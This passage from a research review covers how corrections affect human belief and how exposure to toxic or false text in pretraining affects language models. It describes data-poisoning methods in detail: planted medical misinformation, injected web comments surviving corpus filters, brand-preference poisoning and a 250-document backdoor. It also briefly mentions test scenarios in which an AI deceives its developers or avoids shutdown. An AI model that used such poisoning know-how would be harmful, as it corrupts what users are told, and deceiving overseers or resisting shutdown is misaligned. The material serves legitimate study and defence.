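The gap between invented and real-world claims matters more than the exact averages, because people don't have long-held opinions about invented claims. Walter and Murphy also found smaller effects for political claims than for health claims, and found that rebuttals after people saw the misinformation worked better than forewarnings, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.16. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when people had seen the claim many times, when it came from a credible source,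 or when the correction arrived late. Corrections worked better when they fitted the audience's worldview or came from the original source of the claim.

It is unclear how long the benefit lasts. Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, followed 6,983 people in two experiments and found that the effects of fact-checks had largely faded within two weeks. By contrast, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2021) tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom and found that most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

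### The backfire effect and the failure to find it again

*When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, popularized the idea that corrections backfire. They gave American students a mock news article in which President George W. Bush suggested that Iraq might have passed weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. Some versions added that an official investigation had found that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons before the 2003 invasion. The students then rated how much they agreed that Iraq had the weapons but hid or destroyed them just before American forces arrived. Conservatives who had read the correction agreed more than those who had not. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people may mentally argue against an unwelcome fact and end up more convinced of what they already believed.

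The evidence was limited from the beginning. The first experiment had 130 participants, only some of them conservatives. In a second experiment, conservatives as a group no longer showed backfire on Iraq, though they did on a claim that tax cuts had increased government revenue. The original Iraq statement also made it easy to reconcile the correction with the belief, since hidden weapons would explain why inspectors had found none.

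Wood and Porter then looked for backfire on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), which reported five experiments with more than 10,100 participants and 52 issues, including many that divide Americans along party lines. No correction triggered backfire. On average, people moved towards the facts even when the facts were awkward for their own side.

Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer suggested in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020) that poor measurement may have produced some of the earlier findings of backfire. Many experiments had asked only one question about each belief, and people often answer the same question differently on different days. If someone rates a claim 4 out of 10 before a correction and 5 a week later, the correction seems to have backfired, but the rating might have risen without it. To tell the difference, researchers need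 questions that give stable answers and a comparison group that answers twice without receiving a correction.

Swire-Thompson and others tested directly for backfire in 2022, using 21 false claims and samples of 388 and 532 people. No claim gained more belief among people who saw a correction than among those who didn't. The less stable a claim's ratings were, the more often it seemed to backfire, with a correlation between stability and apparent backfire of −0.61 in one sample and −0.73 in the other. A claim's perceived importance did not predict apparent backfire, although it should have if people were defending their worldview.

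Most researchers now regard backfire as rare, and few treat it as a reason to withhold a correction. Nyhan came to a similar view, and argued in a 2021 article that political misperceptions last because the benefits of corrections fade and because politicians and the media keep repeating the false claims. A correction that works on average can still backfire for a few people. People can also accept a correction without changing their wider opinions. When Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood corrected claims that Donald Trump had made in the 2016 campaign, his supporters became more accurate about the facts but thought no less of him.

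### Repetition and the "false" tag

Another reason to fear backfire, unrelated to politics, was that a correction normally repeats the false claim, and people tend to judge a statement truer because they have seen it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes the 1977 experiment that established it, in which Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate the truth of statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". When participants rated more statements two and four weeks later, they gave higher ratings to those they had seen before, whether or not the statements were true.

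The usual explanation for the illusory truth effect is fluency, meaning that a familiar sentence is easier to process and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 on a scale very similar to Cohen's *d*. The effect was 0.17 for news headlines, and 0.10 when people had judged whether the statements were true at the first reading.

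Early work suggested that people might forget a claim was labeled false while the claim still felt familiar. In a 2005 experiment, Ian Skurnik and colleagues repeatedly told older adults that certain consumer claims were false. The repetition helped them remember this at first, but three days later it made them more likely to remember the claims as true.

The larger body of evidence is more reassuring. Ye and colleagues found that repeating a statement raised its judged truth by 0.43 when nothing at the first reading indicated whether it was true. When something had indicated that it was false, the effect reversed, and people judged repeated statements less true than new ones (−0.18). The size of the reversal seemed to depend on the kind of indication. It was strong when the statements came from a source that people knew to be unreliable (−0.73), and stronger still when people learned only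 after a delay that the statements were false (−1.12).

The figure was 0.04 for plain "false" labels, so people judged repeated statements about as true as new ones. This suggests that the label cancelled the effect of repetition but didn't make people actively disbelieve the statements. That estimate rests on only five results, and its margin of error includes both a modest reversal and an illusory truth effect of nearly the usual size. A general warning that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

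Tests of full corrections have also given little support to the fear that corrections backfire by making myths more familiar. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated a 2017 study in which a leaflet contrasting vaccine myths with facts had appeared to increase belief in the myths. It added a version that listed the myths as false without explanation, which should have been the most likely to backfire. Neither version increased false beliefs, immediately or a week later, and the version contrasting myths with facts reduced them.

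### When the correction is the first that people hear of it

Making a false claim more familiar could do the most harm to people who had never heard it. A correction introduces them to both the falsehood and the rebuttal, and if they later forget the rebuttal, they may be worse off than if they had never seen the correction.

In *Can Corrections Spread Misinformation to New Audiences?* (2020), Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick tested whether corrections can mislead people who haven't already heard the false claim. They chose claims that participants were unlikely to know. Some participants read a correction without having seen the claim stated as fact, while a control group saw neither. Everyone answered questions a week later, so that memory of the correction had time to weaken. Results varied somewhat across the three experiments, which had 1,718 participants in all,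 but overall, people who had read only the correction held no stronger misconceptions than the control group.

*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* varied exposure to the claim and to the correction independently. In an experiment with about 600 people, standalone corrections did not backfire even after a week, but their benefit shrank considerably. The correction accounted for 49% of the otherwise unexplained variation in people's answers on an immediate test and 7% after a week. In a further experiment, corrections seemed to backfire among people who had reason to doubt them, but only in their written answers, not their ratings.

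A correction may also introduce a false claim to people who hadn't seen it. In other experiments with the warehouse story by Connor Desai and Reimers, which Laurent and colleagues discuss, some participants read the correction that the closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty, but not the original report. They referred to the paint and gas as often as people who had read both. The correction may have given them the idea, or they may have guessed at flammable materials anyway. It is hard to tell without a group who had read neither message.

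For most claims, then, a clear and credible rebuttal seems to be a safe way for people to learn that a falsehood exists. But not every rumour is worth rebutting. Correcting an obscure claim still publicises it, and the time might be better spent on a claim that many people already believe.

### How to word a correction

In *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, a group of researchers led by Lewandowsky recommend a fixed order. The writer states the fact, warns that a false claim is coming, mentions the claim once, explains why it is wrong and repeats the fact. Applied to the Moon-landing flag, this might give:

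> The flag on the Moon moved because astronauts were handling it. A misleading claim is going round that the flag was waving in the wind, so the footage must have been filmed on Earth. A rod along the top held the flag out, and with no air to slow it down, it kept swinging after the astronauts twisted the pole.

The explanation has the best support. It tells readers what did move the flag, much as the signs of arson told Johnson and Seifert's readers what might have started the fire. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025) also advises that debunking works best when it includes a detailed reason why the claim is wrong. Conversations in which AI models answer a believer's own reasons have also reduced belief in conspiracy theories. By contrast, *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation*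 (2025) found that brief replies from other social media users had little effect in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, and that adding a link to a fact-check hardly helped.

Naming the claim once is a compromise. Readers need to know what the correction refers to, and the eye-movement study suggests that a reminder helps them replace the old information with the new. Older advice was to avoid repeating the claim, because repetition might make it familiar.

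The order of myth and fact seems to matter least. Journalists often call a correction that begins and ends with the fact a "truth sandwich". *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* compared this format with putting the myth first in two experiments with 1,046 people, using false claims about cancer. Both formats worked well, and the sandwich worked no better. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion from four experiments in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*. Opening with the fact may still make sense for readers who see only the headline.

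## Does reading unwanted text help a model recognise and avoid it?

The experiments on people give little reason to expose anyone to misinformation without a rebuttal. For language models, the best evidence that raw exposure can help comes from toxic text (insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups of people). Models that Li and colleagues trained partly on 4chan posts wrote more toxic text at first, but their toxicity was easier to reduce afterwards. Whether this is a reason to leave misinformation in training data depends on why the exposure helped and how similar misinformation is to toxic text.

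### Why a rare concept is hard to remove

As a model reads, it represents the text so far as a list of numbers called activations. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Many concepts, or features, seem to correspond to directions in this space. Moving the point in one direction might make the next words more hostile, and moving it in another might make them more formal. A model has to track more features than its space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and some overlap.

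Li and colleagues measure this overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. For feature $i$, it is

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is an arrow of length 1 pointing in a feature's direction. The product is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Entanglement is therefore 0 for a feature at right angles to all the others, and 1 for a feature on the same line as another. Suppose that a model's toxicity direction overlaps with its direction for frank talk about the body, with an entanglement of 0.8. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from frank talk about the body, which could make the model worse at answering medical questions.

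They hypothesised that features which rarely occur in the training data end up the most entangled. To test this, they trained tiny models with only four internal dimensions on sequences of symbols from three simple random processes, which gave the models 12 features to represent. They cut the data from one process and then gradually restored it, training ten models on each mixture. The features with plenty of data had an average entanglement of about 0.8. The features with little data started well above that, but their entanglement fell sharply as their data increased, until it was close to the average for the rest.

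If real models behave the same way, a model trained on carefully cleaned text will represent toxicity in a direction that overlaps heavily with the directions for other features, so suppressing its toxicity will also damage other abilities.

### Adding 4chan to clean text

The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained every model on the same set of about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, then added 4chan posts in proportions from 0% to 25%, in five-point steps. They trained two models at each level. Because the amount of clean text stayed constant, a shortage of it can't explain any harm.

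Some of the effect could come from extra text, or from informal text, rather than from toxicity. The most exposed models were trained on 25.7 billion tokens, compared with 20.1 billion for the clean ones, and no comparison model received an equal amount of harmless forum chat. The extra text did not make the models noticeably more capable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained on equal amounts of text scored 31.2% with no 4chan and 32.8% with 20% 4chan.

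To test whether exposure had improved the models' internal representation of toxicity, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. They fitted one to each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, using 8,960 hostile and harmless statements about minority groups from the ToxiGen dataset. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan than in the clean one (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18). But the exposed model had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which matters because steering acts only on the most accurate heads. When the researchers asked the models whether a statement was toxic, accuracy also rose with the share of 4chan.

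### What happened after post-training

The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which pushes the activations away from the toxicity direction while the model writes. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They also compared these methods with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

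The table compares the clean model with the one given 10% 4chan data. Toxicity is the score out of 100 that Perspective API, an automatic rater, gave the models' continuations of ToxiGen prompts. Loss is the next-word loss on ordinary web text, and a higher loss means the treatment did more damage to the model's general language ability.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
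|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Weak steering left the exposed model less than half as toxic as the clean one, with almost no increase in loss. At higher settings, the same steering damages the exposed model more, so it is fairer to compare rows with similar losses. By that comparison, the exposed model was still much less toxic, scoring 8.2 with a loss of 2.85 under medium steering, while the clean model scored 19.8 with a loss of 2.88 under strong steering. The exposed model's lowest score, 2.6, is less impressive because it came with a loss of 3.23. At that loss, the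 model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens, compared with 14 before steering, so some of the drop in toxicity may come from the text making less sense.

The benefit also varies with the method and the test. It was large under DPO and barely visible under supervised fine-tuning. On Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings chosen to provoke toxic completions, weak steering brought the clean model to 24.8 and the exposed one to 20.1, a much narrower gap than on ToxiGen. On 200 adversarial prompts designed to make the models comply with harmful requests, strong steering cut their success rate to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the exposed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

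More exposure was not always better. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity under steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. Under DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15% (26.9) and rose to 29.3 at 20%. Li and colleagues say developers would need to determine the right proportion by experiment. At 10%, developers training a model on 15 trillion tokens would have to find more than a trillion tokens of material like 4chan.

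### Filtering, rewriting and larger models

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues had earlier trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were the worst at identifying toxicity, even after fine-tuning on that task. The mixture of training text evidently mattered as well as the amount. The strictest filter removed 39% of the documents in one corpus, but the models that identified toxicity best had also lost some text, to an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents.

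Longpre and colleagues did not examine whether later training could remove the toxicity caused by exposure. Several groups have since studied related questions in models trained on far more text than Olmo-1B, and their results support exposure, with qualifications.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score web text for harmfulness, then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the text. They fine-tuned each finished model on mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. The model trained on the raw text complied 38.8% of the time, and the model trained only on the safest text complied 43.8% of the time. The rate fell to 33.6% when the researchers restored the less extreme harmful passages, rewritten to explain what was wrong with them. Adding examples of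 refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding essays on why certain acts are harmful lowered it to 20.0%.

Removing harmful text made results worse here, as Li and colleagues would predict. But most of the improvement came from text that somebody had rewritten or answered, and training on the raw text beat filtering it out by only five points. This supports using claim–correction pairs more than it supports leaving conspiracy forums in the data.

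*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, varied when the rewritten material was introduced. Some models trained on it from the start, while others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining before it was added. Another model trained on safe text throughout and was the least safe at the end of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, the safest models were those that started on the rewritten material after 20% or 60%. Introducing it earlier separated safe and harmful text more clearly in the models' activations, so clearer separation did not always go with safer behaviour.

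The largest of these experiments used unwanted text about AI itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on scenarios with two options, one of which had the AI misbehave, for example by deceiving its developers or avoiding being shut down. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text was invented documents in which AIs behaved badly, the figure rose to 51%. After identical post-training, however, the model trained on those documents behaved better than the ordinary one. The team suggests that the mechanism Li and colleagues proposed may explain this.

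That is the closest thing to a replication on another subject, but good examples worked better than bad ones. Documents in which AIs behaved well reduced the base model's figure from 45% to 9%, and the model that had read them was still the best after post-training. Tice and colleagues also report that some other ways of adding documents about badly behaved AIs left models worse even after post-training.

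Rathi and Radford (2026) found a contrary result in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical content, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others normally. Models trained on text with individual medical words blanked out refused new medical questions twice as often as unfiltered models, without refusing more of the other questions. If a model had to know a subject to refuse questions about it, these models should have done badly. Removing whole documents worked less well, since models filtered that way refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

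Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the filtered model only has to detect unfamiliar words in a question. This wouldn't work for toxicity, because a toxic sentence consists mostly of words that also appeared in innocent sentences in the model's training data. Rathi and Radford also found that the filtered models had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, as one would expect if all medicine was equally unfamiliar to them.

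As with toxicity, a model can't recognise misinformation by looking for unfamiliar words, because a hoax about the Moon landings uses the same words as an accurate history of them. Refusing to answer would be a poor goal anyway. Someone who asks why the flag seemed to wave on the Moon needs an explanation, and the models without medical training gave far fewer correct answers about medicine.

Developers still filter pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) tries to make removal more precise by estimating which individual tokens make a model toxic and suppressing their influence during training. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) instead rewrites the text, and fine-tunes models of up to 7 billion parameters on a cleaned-up version of a hate-speech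 collection.

### Recognising a style and recognising a falsehood

All of this work on toxicity depends on finding toxic text, and the words on the page are usually enough to identify it. A classifier described in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) uses only the text of a web page, without any check on whether the page is true. Judged against automatically generated labels, it catches 81% of the toxic pages in its test set, and 88% of the pages it flags are toxic.

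Whether a statement is true depends on the world as well as its wording. "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" and "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899" have the same grammar, tone and vocabulary, but only the first is true. A reader who doesn't know the date can't tell which is false from the wording alone.

*Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) happens to show that making text less toxic doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. The researchers had Google's Gemini model rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from the same 4chan archive that Li and colleagues used, and the average toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one exchange, a poster mixes abuse with the false claim that no left-wing voters in England supported Brexit. The rewritten version removes the abuse but keeps the claim, in a calm, well-punctuated sentence that looks more like something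 from a newspaper.

The same team also turned statements in the posts into quiz questions, and a small model fine-tuned on the rewritten posts answered 92% of them correctly. The answer key also came from the posts, so the score shows that a model efficiently learns the claims in polite text, whether or not anyone has checked them.

Misinformation usually has some features that a reader can see and others that a reader has to look up:

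| Part of a misleading text | Can the text alone reveal it? | What else a judge may need |
|---|---|---|
| Outraged or conspiratorial tone | Yes | Facts, since accurate reports can have the same tone |
| False dichotomy or personal attack | Usually | Knowledge of whether other options exist |
| Vague appeal to "some experts" | Yes | A search for the experts, who may be real |
| Invented citation | Only if the details look odd | A search for the cited work |
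| Wrong date, number or cause | No, unless the text contradicts itself | The right answer |
| Missing context | Rarely | The facts that the writer left out |

The kind of exposure Li and colleagues studied could plausibly help with the top half of the table. A model that has read many conspiracy posts may form a clearer direction for their tone and favourite arguments, and post-training could then push it away from writing that way. The table also shows the limits of this skill. Like players of the game Bad News, the model could become suspicious of accurate accounts too, and it would still miss a false statistic in a neat report.

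The experiment can't show whether exposure helps with unwanted text other than toxic text. When the researchers prompted the models for respectful text, they also asked them to avoid misinformation, but they scored only toxicity. They did not test whether any model had begun to assert the false claims found on 4chan, and they leave other kinds of unwanted text to future work.

### Can a model have a direction for truth?

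Work on probes gives a better argument for exposure than the analogy with toxicity does. Researchers have repeatedly found that a simple probe on a model's activations can separate true statements from false ones, at least for well-known facts. If models do form a direction for truth in their activations, they may need to read false statements to form it.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a small artificial training set to find out how such a direction could arise. Each example contained two facts, such as the capital of one country and the nationality of one statesman. Either both answers were correct or both were replaced with random ones. If the first fact is wrong, the second will be too, so a model that notices the error can lower its loss by no longer predicting the correct answer for the second.

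The models memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 batches of training, but a direction separating true examples from false ones appeared only after about 7,500. It appeared even when just one example in a thousand was false, but not when every example was true. In this setting, a model needed some false examples to develop the direction, but very few. The ordinary web surely contains a larger share of falsehoods than that, and probably still would after imperfect filtering, so the result gives no reason to add more.

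The direction depends on the model comparing the answer in front of it with the one it has memorised, and a mismatch marks the statement as false. The model can therefore recognise a false statement this way only if it has already learned the right answer, which it would have to learn from true text. For a rumour that began after training ended, the model has no stored answer to compare, so it would have to rely on style, general knowledge or a search.

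In these experiments, "true" means the most frequent answer in training. If a myth appears more often than the fact, the same mechanism could mark the fact as the error. The false answers were also random, whereas believers in a conspiracy theory tend to repeat the same false claims. Krestnikov's small models were much worse at rejecting consistent errors than random ones.

Tests on a full-sized model support part of this account. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, sentences about which languages people speak. The probability of the right answer in the next sentence fell by a factor of about 4.6 when the two sentences before it were false rather than true. Steering the model's activations towards truth raised it again. The model had evidently learned the right answers, but it had also learned from its training text that false statements tend to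 appear together.

But the same researchers point out that truth in ordinary text is mixed up with style, topic and frequency, so it is hard to be sure what a probe has found. Suppose someone repeated the 4chan experiment with conspiracy forums and fitted probes to tell forum posts from encyclopedia entries. The probes might reach high accuracy by recognising the posts by their style rather than by their falsehood. Steering the model away from the direction they found would then make it sound like an encyclopedia, but it could still say that the Moon landings were fake. To rule this out, the test would need true and false statements in both styles, so that style didn't indicate which were true. It would also need to check whether the model had started to believe the forums' claims, and whether a separate detector could have recognised those claims without exposing the model to them.

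## Does unlabelled misinformation in training make a model repeat it?

Training on unlabelled falsehoods can make a model assert them, even when it gave the right answer before. How often this happens depends heavily on how much of the training text about that point is false. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on small models. Results from commercial chatbots are harder to interpret because most now search the web before they answer, so a false claim may come from a search result rather than the model's training.

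### Turning a cheetah into a tiger

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued pretraining four open Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 well-established facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest-running animal, and gave each a plausible false alternative, in this case the tiger. They produced thousands of passages stating one version or the other, and nothing in the text showed which were false. The passages were in the style of encyclopedias, news stories, forum posts, social media captions and academic papers. In one false passage, a hockey coach describes teaching beginners to handle the rubber "ball".

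The researchers defined a model's belief as its preference between the two answers:

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{true answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{false answer} \mid \text{question}).$$

A positive Δ means that the model favours the truth. Early in training, Δ for the cheetah question was about +4.5 in one model, which made "cheetah" about 90 times as likely as "tiger". By the end it was about −11.5, and "tiger" was about 100,000 times as likely as "cheetah". (These two values count only the first token of each answer.)

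The table shows the results as the share of false passages increased. The last column gives the average Δ over all 52 questions in the 3-billion-parameter model, again for the first token.

| False share of the passages | Replies giving the false answer, all model sizes | Average Δ, 3-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | Over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | Over 55% | −7.3 |

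Churina and colleagues' abstract says that poisoning at "50–100%" flips more than 55% of responses, but their detailed results support that figure only at 90% and above. The largest model had the highest rate, about 64%. Roughly 25% to 35% of replies matched neither the correct answer nor the false one, and this share changed little as the false passages increased. The models therefore mostly gave false answers in place of correct ones, rather than simply becoming less sure.

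Most of the change came early. When every passage was false, the average Δ in the 3-billion model fell from +0.5 after 100 training steps to −4.8 after 1,161 steps, about a tenth of the way through training. At four passages a step, the model had by then been trained on only about 90 passages about each fact. Churina and colleagues describe individual beliefs as flipping suddenly after long periods of stability. Some of this suddenness may come from scoring only which answer is more probable, because a gradual change in probability then shows up as a flip when one answer overtakes the other.

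The models could also give explanations for the false claims they had learned. When asked why helium's atomic number was 4, an early version of the 7-billion-parameter model replied that helium has four protons (it has two). Later versions kept the false answers but lost the ability to explain them. One had learned that Marseille was the capital of France, but when asked to explain why, it asked for advice on where to stay for a long weekend.

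This deterioration is one reason to be cautious about applying the results to ordinary training. The models were trained only on passages about these facts, with about 900 passages on each by the end, whereas a developer updating a real model would normally include a lot of other text. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell sharply, although according to the abstract the falsehoods left overall performance intact. The scores fell only slightly in models that received similar training without the false answers, so narrow training alone doesn't explain the drop. The biggest model also made a large gain on a logic test, which is harder to explain.

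The models partly retained the true answers. In the cheetah example, the poisoned model's activations favoured "cheetah" through about the first 26 of its 36 layers (successive stages of computation), then switched to "tiger". Copying activations from an unpoisoned version into a late layer restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of the affected cases.

### Which falsehoods have an advantage

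When half the passages were false, the models were still somewhat more likely to give the true answer than the false one. But their existing knowledge did surprisingly little to prevent false answers. With 10% false passages, the 3-billion-parameter model gave the true answer 64% of the time and the false one 8% of the time, so about one in nine of its clear answers was false. That is close to the one in ten expected if the model had simply matched the proportion of false passages.

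Other experiments also show that conflicting statements can coexist in a model. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), models fine-tuned on pairs of conflicting facts gave both versions nearly equal probability. GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, gave them average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, compared with 0.66 for facts with no conflicting version. Small differences in the training text could decide which answer such a model is more likely to give.

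Krestnikov explains why the relevant ratio is between the truth and each individual falsehood. Suppose half of the text on a question is true and the other half is divided equally among five false stories. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the truth a probability of 50% and each false story 10%, so the truth is the most likely answer. If all the false text tells the same story, that story is as likely as the truth. A propaganda campaign that repeats one story therefore has an advantage over the same quantity of unrelated errors.

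Churina and colleagues found that the model moved further towards the false answer on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones. They did not establish why, and 52 facts are too few to settle the question. In their experiment, though, fame could not affect the ratio, because the researchers had fixed it. In a normal corpus, a famous fact appears in thousands of documents, and anyone promoting the opposite has to compete with all of them. Fame may protect a fact mainly because people keep writing about it, and much less because the model has already learned it well.

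Churina and colleagues compare their findings to the illusory truth effect in people, but only as an analogy. People can notice that the same source has told them something 900 times and discount the repetitions, but nothing in the training loss specifically trains a model to do so.

### Small doses in a large corpus

Continued pretraining on a few facts is an extreme case. In pretraining from scratch, misinformation about one subject makes up a tiny part of the corpus, but it can still affect the model. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false medical articles in The Pile, a widely used training corpus. TechSpot reports that they chose 60 topics across general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and used GPT-3.5 to write the articles. They first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text in one of these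 fields. The resulting models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on medical topics that the researchers had not targeted.

The best-known result involved a much smaller dose. Researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. TechSpot also reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this dose, but it gives no rate for a model trained without the misinformation, so the figure doesn't show how many of the errors came from the false articles.

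The falsehoods were less outnumbered than the figure of 0.001% suggests. The 60 topics together appeared in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents, or 0.075% per topic on average. If vaccines were a typical topic, the planted articles would have made up more than 1% of the documents mentioning vaccines. Many genuine documents would also have mentioned vaccines only in passing, while each planted article was about the false claim. The planted articles therefore made up considerably more than 0.001% of the text on the same point, which is the comparison that mattered in Churina's experiment.

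Standard tests did not reveal the problem, as the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. One likely reason is that these benchmarks cover all of medicine, so few questions touch on any particular false claim. Choosing the best of several options is also easier than writing accurate advice. TruthfulQA has the same weakness. Churina's models called a hockey puck a ball, yet their TruthfulQA scores barely changed in most conditions. Testers therefore have to ask about a specific falsehood to find out whether a model has absorbed it.

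According to TechSpot, neither careful prompting nor later fine-tuning repaired the poisoned models. The team instead checked the models' answers against a database of medical relationships. NYU Langone reports that this method flagged 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation.

### From a comment section to a training corpus

Alber and colleagues put false articles directly into the corpus. Someone without access to the corpus would have to post text online and hope that a developer collected it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how often that might work for comments on web pages, which let anybody add text to a site they don't own.

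Their method, called HALFLIFE, estimates the probability that text aimed at a randomly chosen web page ends up in the final training data. Three things have to happen, and the method multiplies their probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{text extracted}) \times P(\text{page survives filtering}).$$

Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. They replaced the comments in the stored copies with their own text and ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open corpus. The inserted text survived conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the resulting documents then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of all the pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) would carry inserted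 text into the corpus.

Filtering removes most pages, but for reasons that have little to do with whether a comment on them is true. The filters work on whole documents, so a false comment below a well-written article is likely to be kept or removed along with it. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training. In a separate test, about two-thirds of the planted claims survived rewriting, as the Brexit claim from 4chan did.

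The researchers point out that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. That figure assumes somebody tries to comment on every page in the archive, and a comment of a few dozen words is much shorter than most encyclopedia articles. The estimate may also be too high, since many sites have defences against automated posting that a stored copy doesn't show, and other developers use different filters. Developers could address the problem by stripping comments from pages or filtering them separately.

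HALFLIFE estimates only whether the text gets into the training data. To test how such text affects a model, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes on data that included short questions and answers favouring one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna. They then tested whether the models favoured the same company in 20 comparisons that were not in the training data. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The table shows how much higher the smallest and largest models scored than a clean model, in percentage points.

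| Planted share of tokens | 65 million parameters, base model | Same, after fine-tuning | 1.3 billion parameters, base model | Same, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The larger base model was much more sensitive to small doses, but it had also trained on 20 times as much text, about 52 billion tokens, so the same percentage gave it 20 times as many planted tokens. Even the lowest dose was about 520,000 planted tokens drawn from only 40 short examples, so each example must have appeared a few hundred times. Repeating the examples ten times as often added another 7.5 points, and a further tenfold increase added almost nothing.

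Fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples then removed most of the effect, and more of it in larger models. This supports the argument that post-training can suppress what a model picks up from bad text, but Alber and colleagues' results count against it. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why they disagree. The car-maker experiment measured a preference between two brands, while Alber and colleagues measured harmful medical statements in the models' free-form text. Brand preference is also a matter of opinion, so the planted text didn't contradict any well-documented fact.

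Graf and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular trigger) in a model, regardless of the model's size or the amount of training data. If the trigger appears nowhere else in the data, no other documents compete with the planted ones, whereas a false claim about vaccines competes with everything else people have written about vaccines. The finding is therefore a poor guide to how many documents it would take to change a model's answer on a familiar subject, though it may be a better guide for an obscure rumour.

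### The Pravda network

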